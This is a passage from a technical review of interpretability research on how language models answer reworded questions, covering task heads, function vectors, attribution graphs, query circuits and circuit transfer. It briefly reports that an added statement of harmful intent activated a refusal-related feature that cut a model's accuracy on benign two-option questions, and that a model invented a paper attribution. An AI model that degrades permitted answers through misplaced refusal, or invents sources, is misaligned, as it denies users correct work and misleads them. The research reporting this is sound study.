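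This probably reflects the similarity of words like "Africa" and "African" more than a shared idea of the continent. Wei and colleagues applied the shift to Llama at layer 28, its last, so no later layer could turn an idea into a word, and the shift must have raised the score of "Asian" directly. An arbitrary code doesn't resemble the continent's name, so late shifts like these would probably fail on codes whether or not the model represents the continent abstractly in earlier layers.

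When a prompt names two countries, a model might also retrieve both facts and choose between them. The best evidence for this comes from tests of the base version of Qwen2.5-3B on questions about capitals. Wei and colleagues changed only the part of the state that indicates "first" or "second" at layer 26. They then continued twice from the same altered state, setting that part to "first" in one continuation and "second" in the other. At each of layers 27 to 29, the two continuations favoured different capitals and passed all the controls on at least 60% of the test questions. None of the three instruction-trained models reached this final test, because Qwen and Llama failed during screening and Gemma narrowly failed on new countries.

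All of these results concern countries and their continents or capitals. The researchers also planned to test the original languages of creative works, but the model they screened preferred the right answer on only 52% of the questions, too few to build the experiment. Qwen answered the questions about Angola and Japan correctly in every wording, so the experiment on those questions can't explain why rewording a question can change a model's answer. To explain that, researchers have to compare prompts that succeed with prompts that fail.

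### Attention heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, made this comparison for 17 simple tasks in 13 models. (This is a different team from the Yang and colleagues who swapped gendered words in biographies.) They used instructions, which describe the task ("The capital city of Japan is"), and example-based prompts, which only illustrate it ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B gave antonyms for the same set of words, it was four times as accurate with some prompts as with others.

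Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head and found that some heads produced words that describe the task. For antonyms, a head in layer 13 gave "opposite" and "reverse", whichever style of prompt was used. Another head, in layer 16, gave "cities" when the task was to name a capital and "companies" when it was to name a product's maker. They call these lexical task heads and distinguish them from retrieval heads, whose outputs contain the answer itself, such as "Tokyo".

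On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for instructions and examples in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The criterion is lenient, because a head qualifies if at least one of its ten top-ranked tokens is on the researchers' list of words for the task on only 10% of the prompts. A head could also qualify on an instruction just by copying a word from it. But copying can't explain the overlap for most tasks, because a prompt like "dog: dogs; shoe: shoes; mouse:" contains no word for "plural", yet one of the shared heads gives "multiple".

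To test what the heads do, the researchers recorded their average outputs on full prompts and patched them into a prompt that contained only "Japan:". When they scaled up the averages, the model began to name the capital, and averages from instructions worked about as well as averages from examples. Averages from questions about currencies, which use some of the same heads, did not make the model name the capital. The heads' outputs therefore contain information about the particular task.

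This restored between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. On tasks at the low end, most of what the model needs must come from somewhere else. The experiment also shows what these heads can do for a prompt that contains no task, which is different from what they normally do. If other heads supply the same information in a full prompt, the model may not need these ones. Switching them off in prompts that the model answers correctly would test whether it does.

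### Strong and weak activation

Yang and colleagues then found that prompts the model answered correctly activated more lexical task heads than prompts it got wrong, and that the heads' output vectors were longer on average. Adding more examples to a prompt usually had the same effect. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active heads or the strength of their output. The researchers conclude that the model often fails because the heads for the right task are too weakly active.

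These are correlations, and adding examples changes much else in the prompt. To test for causation, the researchers took prompts the model had answered wrongly and replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with scaled-up averages from prompts it had answered correctly. This fixed some of the wrong answers. As the scaling increased, more of the retrieval heads found the right answer, and those heads contributed more to its score. This fits the proposed mechanism, in which lexical task heads specify which fact about the subject to retrieve and retrieval heads fetch it.

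The repair is weaker evidence about what caused the original failures. Accuracy on the selected prompts started at zero, so the edit could not lower it. To judge how specific the edit is, we would also need to know how many correct answers it spoils. If weak activation were the whole problem, returning the heads to the level they reach on prompts the model answers correctly should usually be enough. If a head must be amplified well beyond that level, the amplification may be compensating for a different fault.

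### The Bluesmobile and competing tasks

The Bluesmobile is the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*, and the task is to name its maker, Dodge. Yang and colleagues describe two ways the model gets this wrong. In one, it answers with the title of the film. They attribute this to free association, in which the signal for "name the company" is too weak, so the model produces something else it associates with the car.

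In the other case, the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:" suggests a different task, and the model answers "America". Hwasong-6 is a missile, and North Korea is both its maker and its country of origin. To see why the model gave this answer, the researchers compared prompts containing this ambiguous example with prompts that asked about the same products with clearer examples, such as "Gmail: Google". The ambiguous prompts activated fewer of the heads for naming a company, and activated them more weakly, while activating the heads for naming a country more strongly.

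The researchers found a similar pattern in a task with pairs of numbers. When the examples showed that the rule was to pick the even number, the model did so 94% of the time. When the examples fitted both "pick the even number" and "pick the first number", it scored 0%. But that score counts only one of two reasonable interpretations as correct. "America" is also a fair answer to a question about where the Bluesmobile comes from. In both cases the model may have followed the prompt well but inferred a different task from the one the researchers intended.

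Competing tasks are therefore a plausible explanation for some flips, since a rewording could also favour one reading over another. But Yang and colleagues changed the examples in the prompt, not the wording of a question, and they describe their results as initial evidence. They also measured the competing heads without suppressing them. If suppressing the heads for countries made the model answer "Dodge", that would show the competing task caused the error.

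### Why earlier work found mostly separate heads

The 73% overlap is surprising because earlier research had found the opposite. Todd and colleagues identified the heads that carry a task by patching them one at a time into prompts with shuffled answers, as in the antonym example above. In GPT-J, they kept the ten heads with the largest average effect across many tasks. To get a function vector $v_t$ for a task $t$, they add up the average outputs of the chosen heads $A$ on that task:

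$$v_t = \sum_{a \in A} \bar a_t$$

Adding this vector to the residual stream makes the model perform the task in a prompt that doesn't mention it. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) scored heads similarly, averaging over 37 tasks.

Todd and colleagues used examples to specify the tasks. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the method to instructions, using unrelated text of similar probability as the corrupted version. When the prompt contained no instruction, the resulting vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had only four heads in common in the Llama-3.1-8B models and seven in the Llama-3.2-3B models. This is still far more than chance,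 since two random sets of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they contain different information. But in some cases adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the benefit came from making a bigger change.

Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors also depend on the format of the question. Vectors for the same task were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. The researchers then selected heads by a different criterion, choosing those whose outputs were similar for the same task, whatever the format. They call the sum of these outputs a concept vector. In the four models they tested, the top ten heads for function vectors and the top ten for concept vectors had at most one in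 common.

The practical difference shows up in steering. In one example, a prompt to Llama-3.1-70B mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty", which the model tended to translate. The researchers added antonym vectors taken from three formats. The table shows the token whose probability rose most, with the increase in percentage points:

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
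|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended, French | "su" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

("Su" is presumably the start of "sucré", French for "sweet".) The function vector carried the language or layout of its source along with the task. The concept vector carried mainly the task, but across the experiment it had smaller effects than a function vector from the matching format. It had almost no effect in prompts without examples. So in these models, the heads that represent a task most consistently are not the ones that most control the answer.

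The disagreement with Yang and colleagues is therefore partly about which heads to count. They selected heads based on the words in the heads' outputs, and found that these heads mostly differed from the top 20 function-vector heads in the same model. They also patched all the lexical task heads together and amplified them, which can reveal an effect too small to detect one head at a time. A model could easily represent a task in several ways at once, some shared between prompt styles and some not, so the 73% figure doesn't mean that 73% of the processing is shared. Comparing whole circuits for differently worded questions is a separate problem.

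### Edits that produce unnatural states

All of these experiments assume that the model's response to an edited state shows how it handles ordinary ones, but that assumption can fail. Yang and colleagues tried to make a model write Python instead of JavaScript by amplifying the heads whose outputs name Python. At a moderate strength, it switched to Python 90% of the time. In one example, when the researchers multiplied the heads' average output by six, the model wrote Python code inside JavaScript comments, as though following both languages at once. When they multiplied it by ten, the model only repeated the word "Python". A normal prompt is unlikely to drive the heads that far, so the last result is weak evidence of how the model usually chooses a language.

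Smaller edits can also create unusual states. After Wei and colleagues delete a request, the state is halfway between Angola and Japan along the request direction, a position that may not result from any question. After they reverse a request, the state combines Japan's request with whatever the model has already retrieved about Africa. Random edits of the same size do not rule out this problem, because they may push the state outside its normal range in a different way that affects the answer less.

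Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, address this by measuring how a change of prompt actually moves hidden states. They gave models the same set of texts after two different questions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They then looked for a single map that would turn the states after the first question into the states after the second. The simplest kind adds the same vector $b$ to every state. An affine map can also stretch the states and mix their dimensions, using a matrix $M$:

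$$x' = x + b \qquad \text{or} \qquad x' = b + (x - a)M$$

The researchers fitted each map on some of the texts and tested it on others by replacing the hidden state at the prompt's final token in one layer. Adding a single vector accounted for the largest share of the change and was enough to move the models' answers towards the second question. But adding the same vector to every text's state leaves the distances between texts unchanged, so it can't bring texts with the same emotion closer together, as actually changing the question does. The affine map came close to reproducing that grouping, and the answers improved further. An edit along one direction, like most of those above, may therefore capture much of how a new question changes the hidden state but miss how the model reorganises the information it needs to answer.

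Even a perfect copy of the second question's state would not fully reproduce the effect of asking that question, because the earlier token positions would still hold vectors computed for the first question, and later layers can attend to them. Cheng and Kriegeskorte therefore use the real state from the second question as the upper limit for their maps, and distinguish this from asking the second question directly.

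Another limitation is that nearly all of these experiments use simple tasks that can be described in a word or two and have equally short answers. Such tasks suit methods that look for one direction or for heads that name the task. Yang and colleagues also tried two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located. Activating the heads for both steps recovered between 12% and 50% of performance. They note that their method could miss tasks with no simple name, and many questions people ask a chat assistant are of that kind.

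## Tracing the path from one question to its answer

Activation patching works best when researchers already suspect a particular component, such as a head whose output identifies the task. To explain how a model answers a two-step question this way, they would have to guess both steps in advance. An attribution graph doesn't require such guesses. For one prompt and one token of the answer, it shows which features inside the model influenced which others as the model produced that token.

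### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the procedure that Anthropic's researchers use. They begin by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. It has up to tens of millions of units, but training keeps nearly all of them inactive on any one token, which makes each easier to interpret. These units are the features in the graph:

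$$a_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(E_\ell\, x_\ell), \qquad \hat y_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} D_{k\to\ell}\, a_k$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the input vector to the MLP in layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ lists the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat y_\ell$ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Each feature takes its input from one layer but can contribute to the estimates for that layer and every later one. Training adjusts the matrices $E$ and $D$ to reduce the error in $\hat y_\ell$ while penalising active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7%.

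These errors add up if the transcoder replaces the MLPs without any correction. When the researchers tried this with a small 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. (They had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80% confident.) They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study, which adds back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and position. They also freeze attention by reusing the attention weights from the original run. The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original because the researchers built it to do so, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

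With attention and the rescaling steps frozen, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad z_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source feature's activation, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum over all direct routes from that feature to the target, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The target's total input, $z_t$, is the sum of the influences on it, including those from the prompt's tokens and from the error terms, which nobody can interpret or trace back any further.

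Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph to the parts that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections, and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. In a prompt about an acronym, for example, they merged three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts, because only the letter D mattered there.

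The result is a hypothesis about the original model, which the researchers test by intervening on that model. They usually reverse the sign of a group's activations and check whether other groups and the answer change as the graph predicts. This test is weaker than it sounds because Ameisen and colleagues keep attention frozen during it and typically report the layer where the intervention has the largest effect. Their way of intervening also produces some of the predicted effects on other features automatically, so Lindsey and colleagues, who applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

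### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have first worked out that the state is Texas, or memorised a similar sentence. Lindsey and colleagues found a two-step route in the graph. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital features together activate features that promote "Austin". Some Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly.

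The researchers then changed groups of features in the original model:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | Features for naming a capital weaken, but Texas features barely change |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model gives words that aren't capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

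The California features came from the graph for the same question about Oakland. This swap is the best evidence for the intermediate step, because damaging the model might stop it from answering "Austin" but would be very unlikely to make it answer "Sacramento". The third row makes it less likely that California features promote "Sacramento" in any context, since the model also needs the features for naming a capital. Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, but they required a stronger intervention.

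The swap doesn't show how much the two-step route contributes compared with the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes working in parallel in almost every prompt they examined. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before it gets a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represent concepts related to that fact. So when rewording a question changes the answer, the rewording may have changed how much each route contributes rather than broken a single step.

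### A known name and an unknown one

When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Basketball". If the name is Michael Batkin, it apologises and says it can't find a record of such a person. The model seems to identify the task in both cases, since the graph for the Batkin question contains features that promote naming a sport.

But other features, which Lindsey and colleagues label "can't answer", outweigh them. These receive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant, so they appear to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. In the Jordan question, features for Michael Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress both the "can't answer" features and the features for unfamiliar names, allowing the model to answer.

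An attribution graph normally contains only active features, so the Jordan graph alone would not have shown this suppression. The researchers found it by comparing the two questions and looking for whatever suppressed the features active for Batkin. Someone studying a single puzzling answer may not know which other question to compare it with.

Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Inhibiting them in the Jordan question sometimes made it produce words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". But activating the features for unfamiliar names didn't stop the model from answering about Jordan. The interventions that worked were also much stronger than the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

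The same mechanism can explain some invented answers. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When the user asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without intervention. Activating the same features made it invent a paper.

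In the Karpathy case, the model seems to have recognised the name and, because of that, responded as if it had the answer. The probes in *No Answer Needed* may have detected the same kind of recognition. Recognising the name explains why the model answered at all but not why it picked that paper, though Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a famous deep learning paper is a plausible guess for a deep learning researcher.

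### How often the method works, and on which models

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from this quarter, and even in these cases the graphs capture only a small part of the computation. So the studies show that a model can answer a question through an unspoken intermediate step, but they don't show how often it does.

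Tracing sometimes works on longer questions. In one example, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and the model has to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, and the graph contained features for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentions. When the researchers inhibited these features, the model asked about appetite instead, a question that fits another diagnosis it had represented. In a different medical case, the model chose chest pain, and the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether it had compared the possible diagnoses.

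Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in October 2024 and is now several generations old. Researchers have since used other tools to find unspoken intermediate steps in newer models, for example the J-lens in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also traced features in Claude Opus 4.6 during the audit with the rigged calculator. But Anthropic's most detailed later studies of attention, as recently as May 2026, still mostly examine Haiku.

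In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also moved away from its long-term aim of breaking whole models down into interpretable parts and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This leaves more unwritten steps to find, but the team now also describes models at other levels of abstraction instead of relying on complete traces.

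### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing attention makes the graph easy to compute, but the graph then can't explain why a head attended to particular tokens. Suppose a user asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B", and the graph traces this to the letter B in the list of options. This is accurate but nearly useless, because it doesn't show how the model chose B over A and C.

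Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this choice. A head's score before softmax is the match between one position's query and another's key. The researchers write the vectors at both positions as sums of features and multiply out:

$$\text{score} = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\,\big(v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

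Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are feature activations on the query and key sides, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is the amount by which one pair of features raised or lowered the score. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph. To do this, they had to replace the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer, because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between two features. But influences through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so they may hold only for that exact prompt.

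In the World War II question, the important heads attend to features that mark an answer as correct, and they do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Interventions that moved these features from one option to another supported this account of how the model chose a letter. But the researchers couldn't fully explain how the model had marked 1945 as correct, because error terms hid much of the information arriving from the question.

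When a user asks whether a banana is yellow, Kamath and colleagues found that one group of attention heads responds if the colour fits the object and another responds if it doesn't. Exchanging "yellow" for "red" on the query side of these heads flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also responded to whether 18 + 5 = 23 was correct. The researchers found no clear evidence of the method one might expect, in which the model retrieves the banana's colour and compares it with "yellow". So "Is a banana yellow?" and "What colour is a banana?" may use different mechanisms, even though they depend on the same fact.

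The method can also show why context changes an answer. *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee et al., 2025) added a statement of harmful intent to 129 two-option questions, which lowered Haiku's accuracy from 100% to 48.1%. A single refusal-related feature reduced attention to the correct option, and steering against that feature raised accuracy to 93%.

The formula explains the score for one position, but softmax makes the attention each position receives depend on the other positions' scores, so a head may attend to one option mainly because another scored badly. The researchers still have to find such cases by hand. Labels for heads may also be too narrow. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that the mechanism behind multiple-choice answers also selects items in many other kinds of text, and notes that a head's behaviour across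 ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

### Looking for a circuit inside the original model

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) search the original network, rather than a replacement model, for a query circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces its answer to one question. The nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs, and each connection carries one component's output to a later one. Their main test model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, has 386,713 such connections.

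To find the important connections, the researchers compare the question with a corrupted version. For multiple-choice questions, they keep the options but replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" A connection matters if replacing its value with the one from the corrupted version changes the model's preference for the right option. Because the answer to both versions is a letter, the method mostly picks out connections that relate the question to the options. Testing every connection separately can take hours per question even in an older model, GPT-2 Large, so the researchers use gradients to estimate every connection's importance score at once. They keep the highest-scoring connections, up to a fixed number, and test whether these reproduce the model's behaviour.

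Their measure of success is normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF):

$$\mathrm{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{circuit}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

$L$ is the right option's lead over the average of the wrong ones. $L_{\text{model}}$ and $L_{\text{circuit}}$ are the leads that the full model and the circuit give on the real question, and $L_{\text{corrupted}}$ is the full model's lead on the corrupted version. A circuit scores 1 if $L_{\text{circuit}}$ equals $L_{\text{model}}$, and 0 if the two differ by at least as much as $L_{\text{model}}$ and $L_{\text{corrupted}}$ do.

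Wu and Barez give three examples from marketing questions, with leads measured in probability. The older score in the table is the fraction of the difference that the circuit recovers, $(L_{\text{circuit}} - L_{\text{corrupted}})/(L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{corrupted}})$:

| Connections kept | Model | Corrupted | Circuit | Older score | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
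| 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

For the second question, the rounded leads give $1 - 0.08/0.22 = 0.64$. (The published 0.68 presumably comes from unrounded values.) For the first question, the circuit favours the right answer while the full model slightly favours the wrong ones. The older score rises above 1, its value for a perfect match, while NDF is 0. The 0 is more appropriate, because a circuit that corrects the model's mistake can't explain why the model made it. But NDF can be harsh when the corrupted question barely changes the lead, since even a small mismatch then gives a score of 0.

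### Sampling several circuits

On a single question, the gradient scores are noisy, and they don't account for connections that matter only in combination. Averaging over many questions reduces the noise, but the resulting circuit is no longer specific to one question. Wu and Barez instead use Best-of-N sampling. They have GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of a question, score the connections separately for the original and each paraphrase, and build ten candidate circuits. They test all ten on the original question and keep the one with the highest NDF.

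Wu and Barez tried this on nine subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the best circuits with 5,000 connections, or 1.3% of the total, had an average NDF of about 0.6, which they describe as recovering about 60% of performance. This means that the circuit comes, on average, within about 40% of the gap between the real and corrupted questions, not that it answers 60% of the questions correctly. Without sampling, circuits needed about 200,000 connections (51.7%) to do as well.

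Choosing the best of ten circuits by the same measure used to report the result could inflate it, but selection alone can't explain the 0.6, because the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits exceeded 50,000 connections. Adding random noise to the scores of the original question also produced some small, faithful circuits, though paraphrases worked better. Part of the benefit may come from trying several slightly different sets of connections. Since the circuits found from different paraphrases overlap only partly, the chosen circuit is probably one of several that would work.

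These models are small. Most experiments used the 1-billion-parameter Llama model or the even smaller GPT-2 Small, and the largest model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In that model, circuits of 5,000 connections, about 0.3% of the total, reached an average NDF of 0.4. Without sampling, even circuits of 300,000 connections did worse. We can't infer from these results how small a faithful circuit would be in a current frontier model.

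### Cost, detail and faithfulness

The two methods put their costs in different places:

| | Attribution graph | Query circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About 210 hours on one H100 chip for a 2B model and 3,844 for a 9B model (estimates) | None |
| Work per question | One to two hours of reading by a trained person when the method works, plus checks | About two minutes of computing per circuit for a 1B model, then interpretation |
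| What the nodes are | Features with labels such as "Texas" | Whole attention heads and MLPs |
| Attention | Frozen, unless researchers add the later method | Includes connections that determine where heads look |

A query circuit takes less compute to find than an attribution graph but is much harder to read. A list of 5,000 connections might show that information passed from one head to an MLP, but not that the information was "Texas". The labels in an attribution graph make such a step visible, but someone has to supply them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has language models do the labelling and grouping. The method produces useful annotations, but the researchers tested it on only 15 reference graphs from one model, and it ignores where in the prompt and network each feature is active.

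The methods' faithfulness scores aren't comparable because they measure different things. For query circuits, NDF measures how well part of the original model reproduces one number at the output. Two circuits could have the same NDF but compute that number in different ways. For attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues check the intermediate steps. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. When they made the same change in both the local replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged more in later layers.

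A cross-layer transcoder can also shorten the path. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven steps through Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other from layer to layer in the original model, the graph doesn't show it.

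Tracing neurons directly may combine some of the advantages of both methods. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the original model's MLP neurons, so they don't need to train a transcoder. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. On questions like the one about Dallas, they found small groups of neurons that link a city to its state, and steering these changed the answer. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did clearly worse than transcoders on all their measures, but they selected neurons by setting weak activations to zero. Arora and colleagues instead use gradients to find the neurons that affect the output.

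Wu and Barez tried to make query circuits readable by adding sparse autoencoders after finding each circuit. They used prompts such as "The doctor said that", which GPT-2 Small tends to continue with "he", and removed the gender-related features found in each circuit. The gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" started at about 0.54. Over 32 prompts, removing the features reduced it by an average of 0.063 for the most faithful circuits and 0.011 for the least faithful. Features found in circuits with a higher NDF therefore had more influence on the answer, but even those from the best circuits accounted for only a small part of the bias.

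## Do reworded questions run through the same circuit?

When Wu and Barez look for a circuit that explains one question, they also try circuits found on its paraphrases. This makes most sense if the model uses much the same circuit for every wording. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) state that assumption in *Circuit Fingerprints*, where they describe circuits as stable structures in the weights that the model doesn't construct anew for each input. But other researchers have found circuits that differ a great deal between prompts posing the same task in different words.

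If two wordings of a question share a circuit, a flip in the answer must come from a difference in what passes through that circuit, and an explanation for one wording should mostly apply to the other. If they use different circuits, researchers have to trace each wording separately, and a correction that works for one may not work for the other.

### Overlap and transfer

The simplest way to compare two circuits is to count the connections they share. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are their sets of connections, the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union (IoU), is

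$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with no connections in common score 0. Two circuits of 1,000 connections each that share half of them score only 0.33, because the 500 shared connections are divided by the 1,500 distinct connections in the two circuits combined. Larger circuits also score higher by chance. Two random circuits would score about 0.03 if each contained 5% of a model's connections, and about 0.33 if each contained half.

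Overlap describes what the circuits contain. To compare what they do, researchers test for transfer, meaning whether a circuit found on one wording reproduces the model's behaviour on another. Let $f(C_A, B)$ be the faithfulness of wording $A$'s circuit when tested on wording $B$. The shortfall is then

$$\Delta_{A \to B} = f(C_B, B) - f(C_A, B)$$

$A$'s circuit transfers to $B$ if it explains $B$ about as well as $B$'s own circuit does. Transfer can succeed from $A$ to $B$ but fail from $B$ to $A$. It can also succeed when the two circuits have few connections in common, since different connections might do the same job, or fail when they share most of their connections, since they might differ in one that matters.

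### The indirect-object task

Much of the evidence comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", and the right answer is "Mary". A person could solve it by ruling out the name that appears twice and giving the other one. Even GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, can do it.

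Changing "Mary and John" to "John and Mary" doesn't change the meaning or the answer, so it is a rewording, though a very small one. Researchers call the original order ABBA and the swapped order BABA, where A is the person who receives the bottle and B the person who gives it.

### Evidence for different circuits

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every IOI prompt that the model answered correctly, using prompts with both name orders and 15 surface wordings. Their method starts from an attention head that affects the answer and splits its attention score for a token into contributions from earlier components, each along one direction that the head responds to. It removes the largest contributions until the head stops attending to that token. The removed contributions, which the researchers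 call signals, become connections in the circuit. The method then repeats these steps for earlier heads.

The researchers grouped the circuits by overlap. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two distinct clusters, one for each name order, and the surface wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the surface wording. The same rewording can change the circuit a lot in one model and very little in another.

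For GPT-2, the labels on the signals suggest how the traces for the two name orders differ. One head late in the network (head 9 in layer 9) fetches the answer in both orders. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, which draws the later head's attention to it. When the answer is the first name, the later head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these labels, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. They did not test whether circuits from one cluster work on prompts from the other, so they have shown that the traces differ but not that the difference affects the answer.

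Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a similar pattern in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, using a method that scores connections by gradients. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in each of three simple tasks, including IOI. Another task was to choose a singular or plural verb after a phrase like "The book on the table". In GPT-2 Small, the templates for this task (sentence patterns with slots for different words) fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but barely between groups.

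Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can express the task in countless templates. They also tested models trained to keep most of their weights at zero, which might have forced the templates to share a circuit. Overlap between templates did rise as the models became sparser, but overlap between different tasks rose too, so the models may just have been reusing the same parts for more purposes. In one example of failed transfer, the researchers used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

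Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested transfer systematically. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the kind of names involved, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. Each circuit contained the top 5% of the model's connections. The researchers counted a failure when the shortfall was larger than they would expect from the choice of test prompts:

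| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which item is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. The failures can be large, as in the box task, where the prompt lists which item is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

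However, asking about the eighth item instead of the first changes the question, and so does adding a third person to an IOI sentence. Switching from active to passive is much closer to rewording, but the totals combine all these changes, and the box task alone supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. Even a small shortfall counts as a failure if it exceeds the noise. The strongest evidence for separate mechanisms comes from the seven pairs where transfer failed in both directions. When transfer fails in only one direction, the more general circuit may include what the other one does.

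### Evidence for one mechanism

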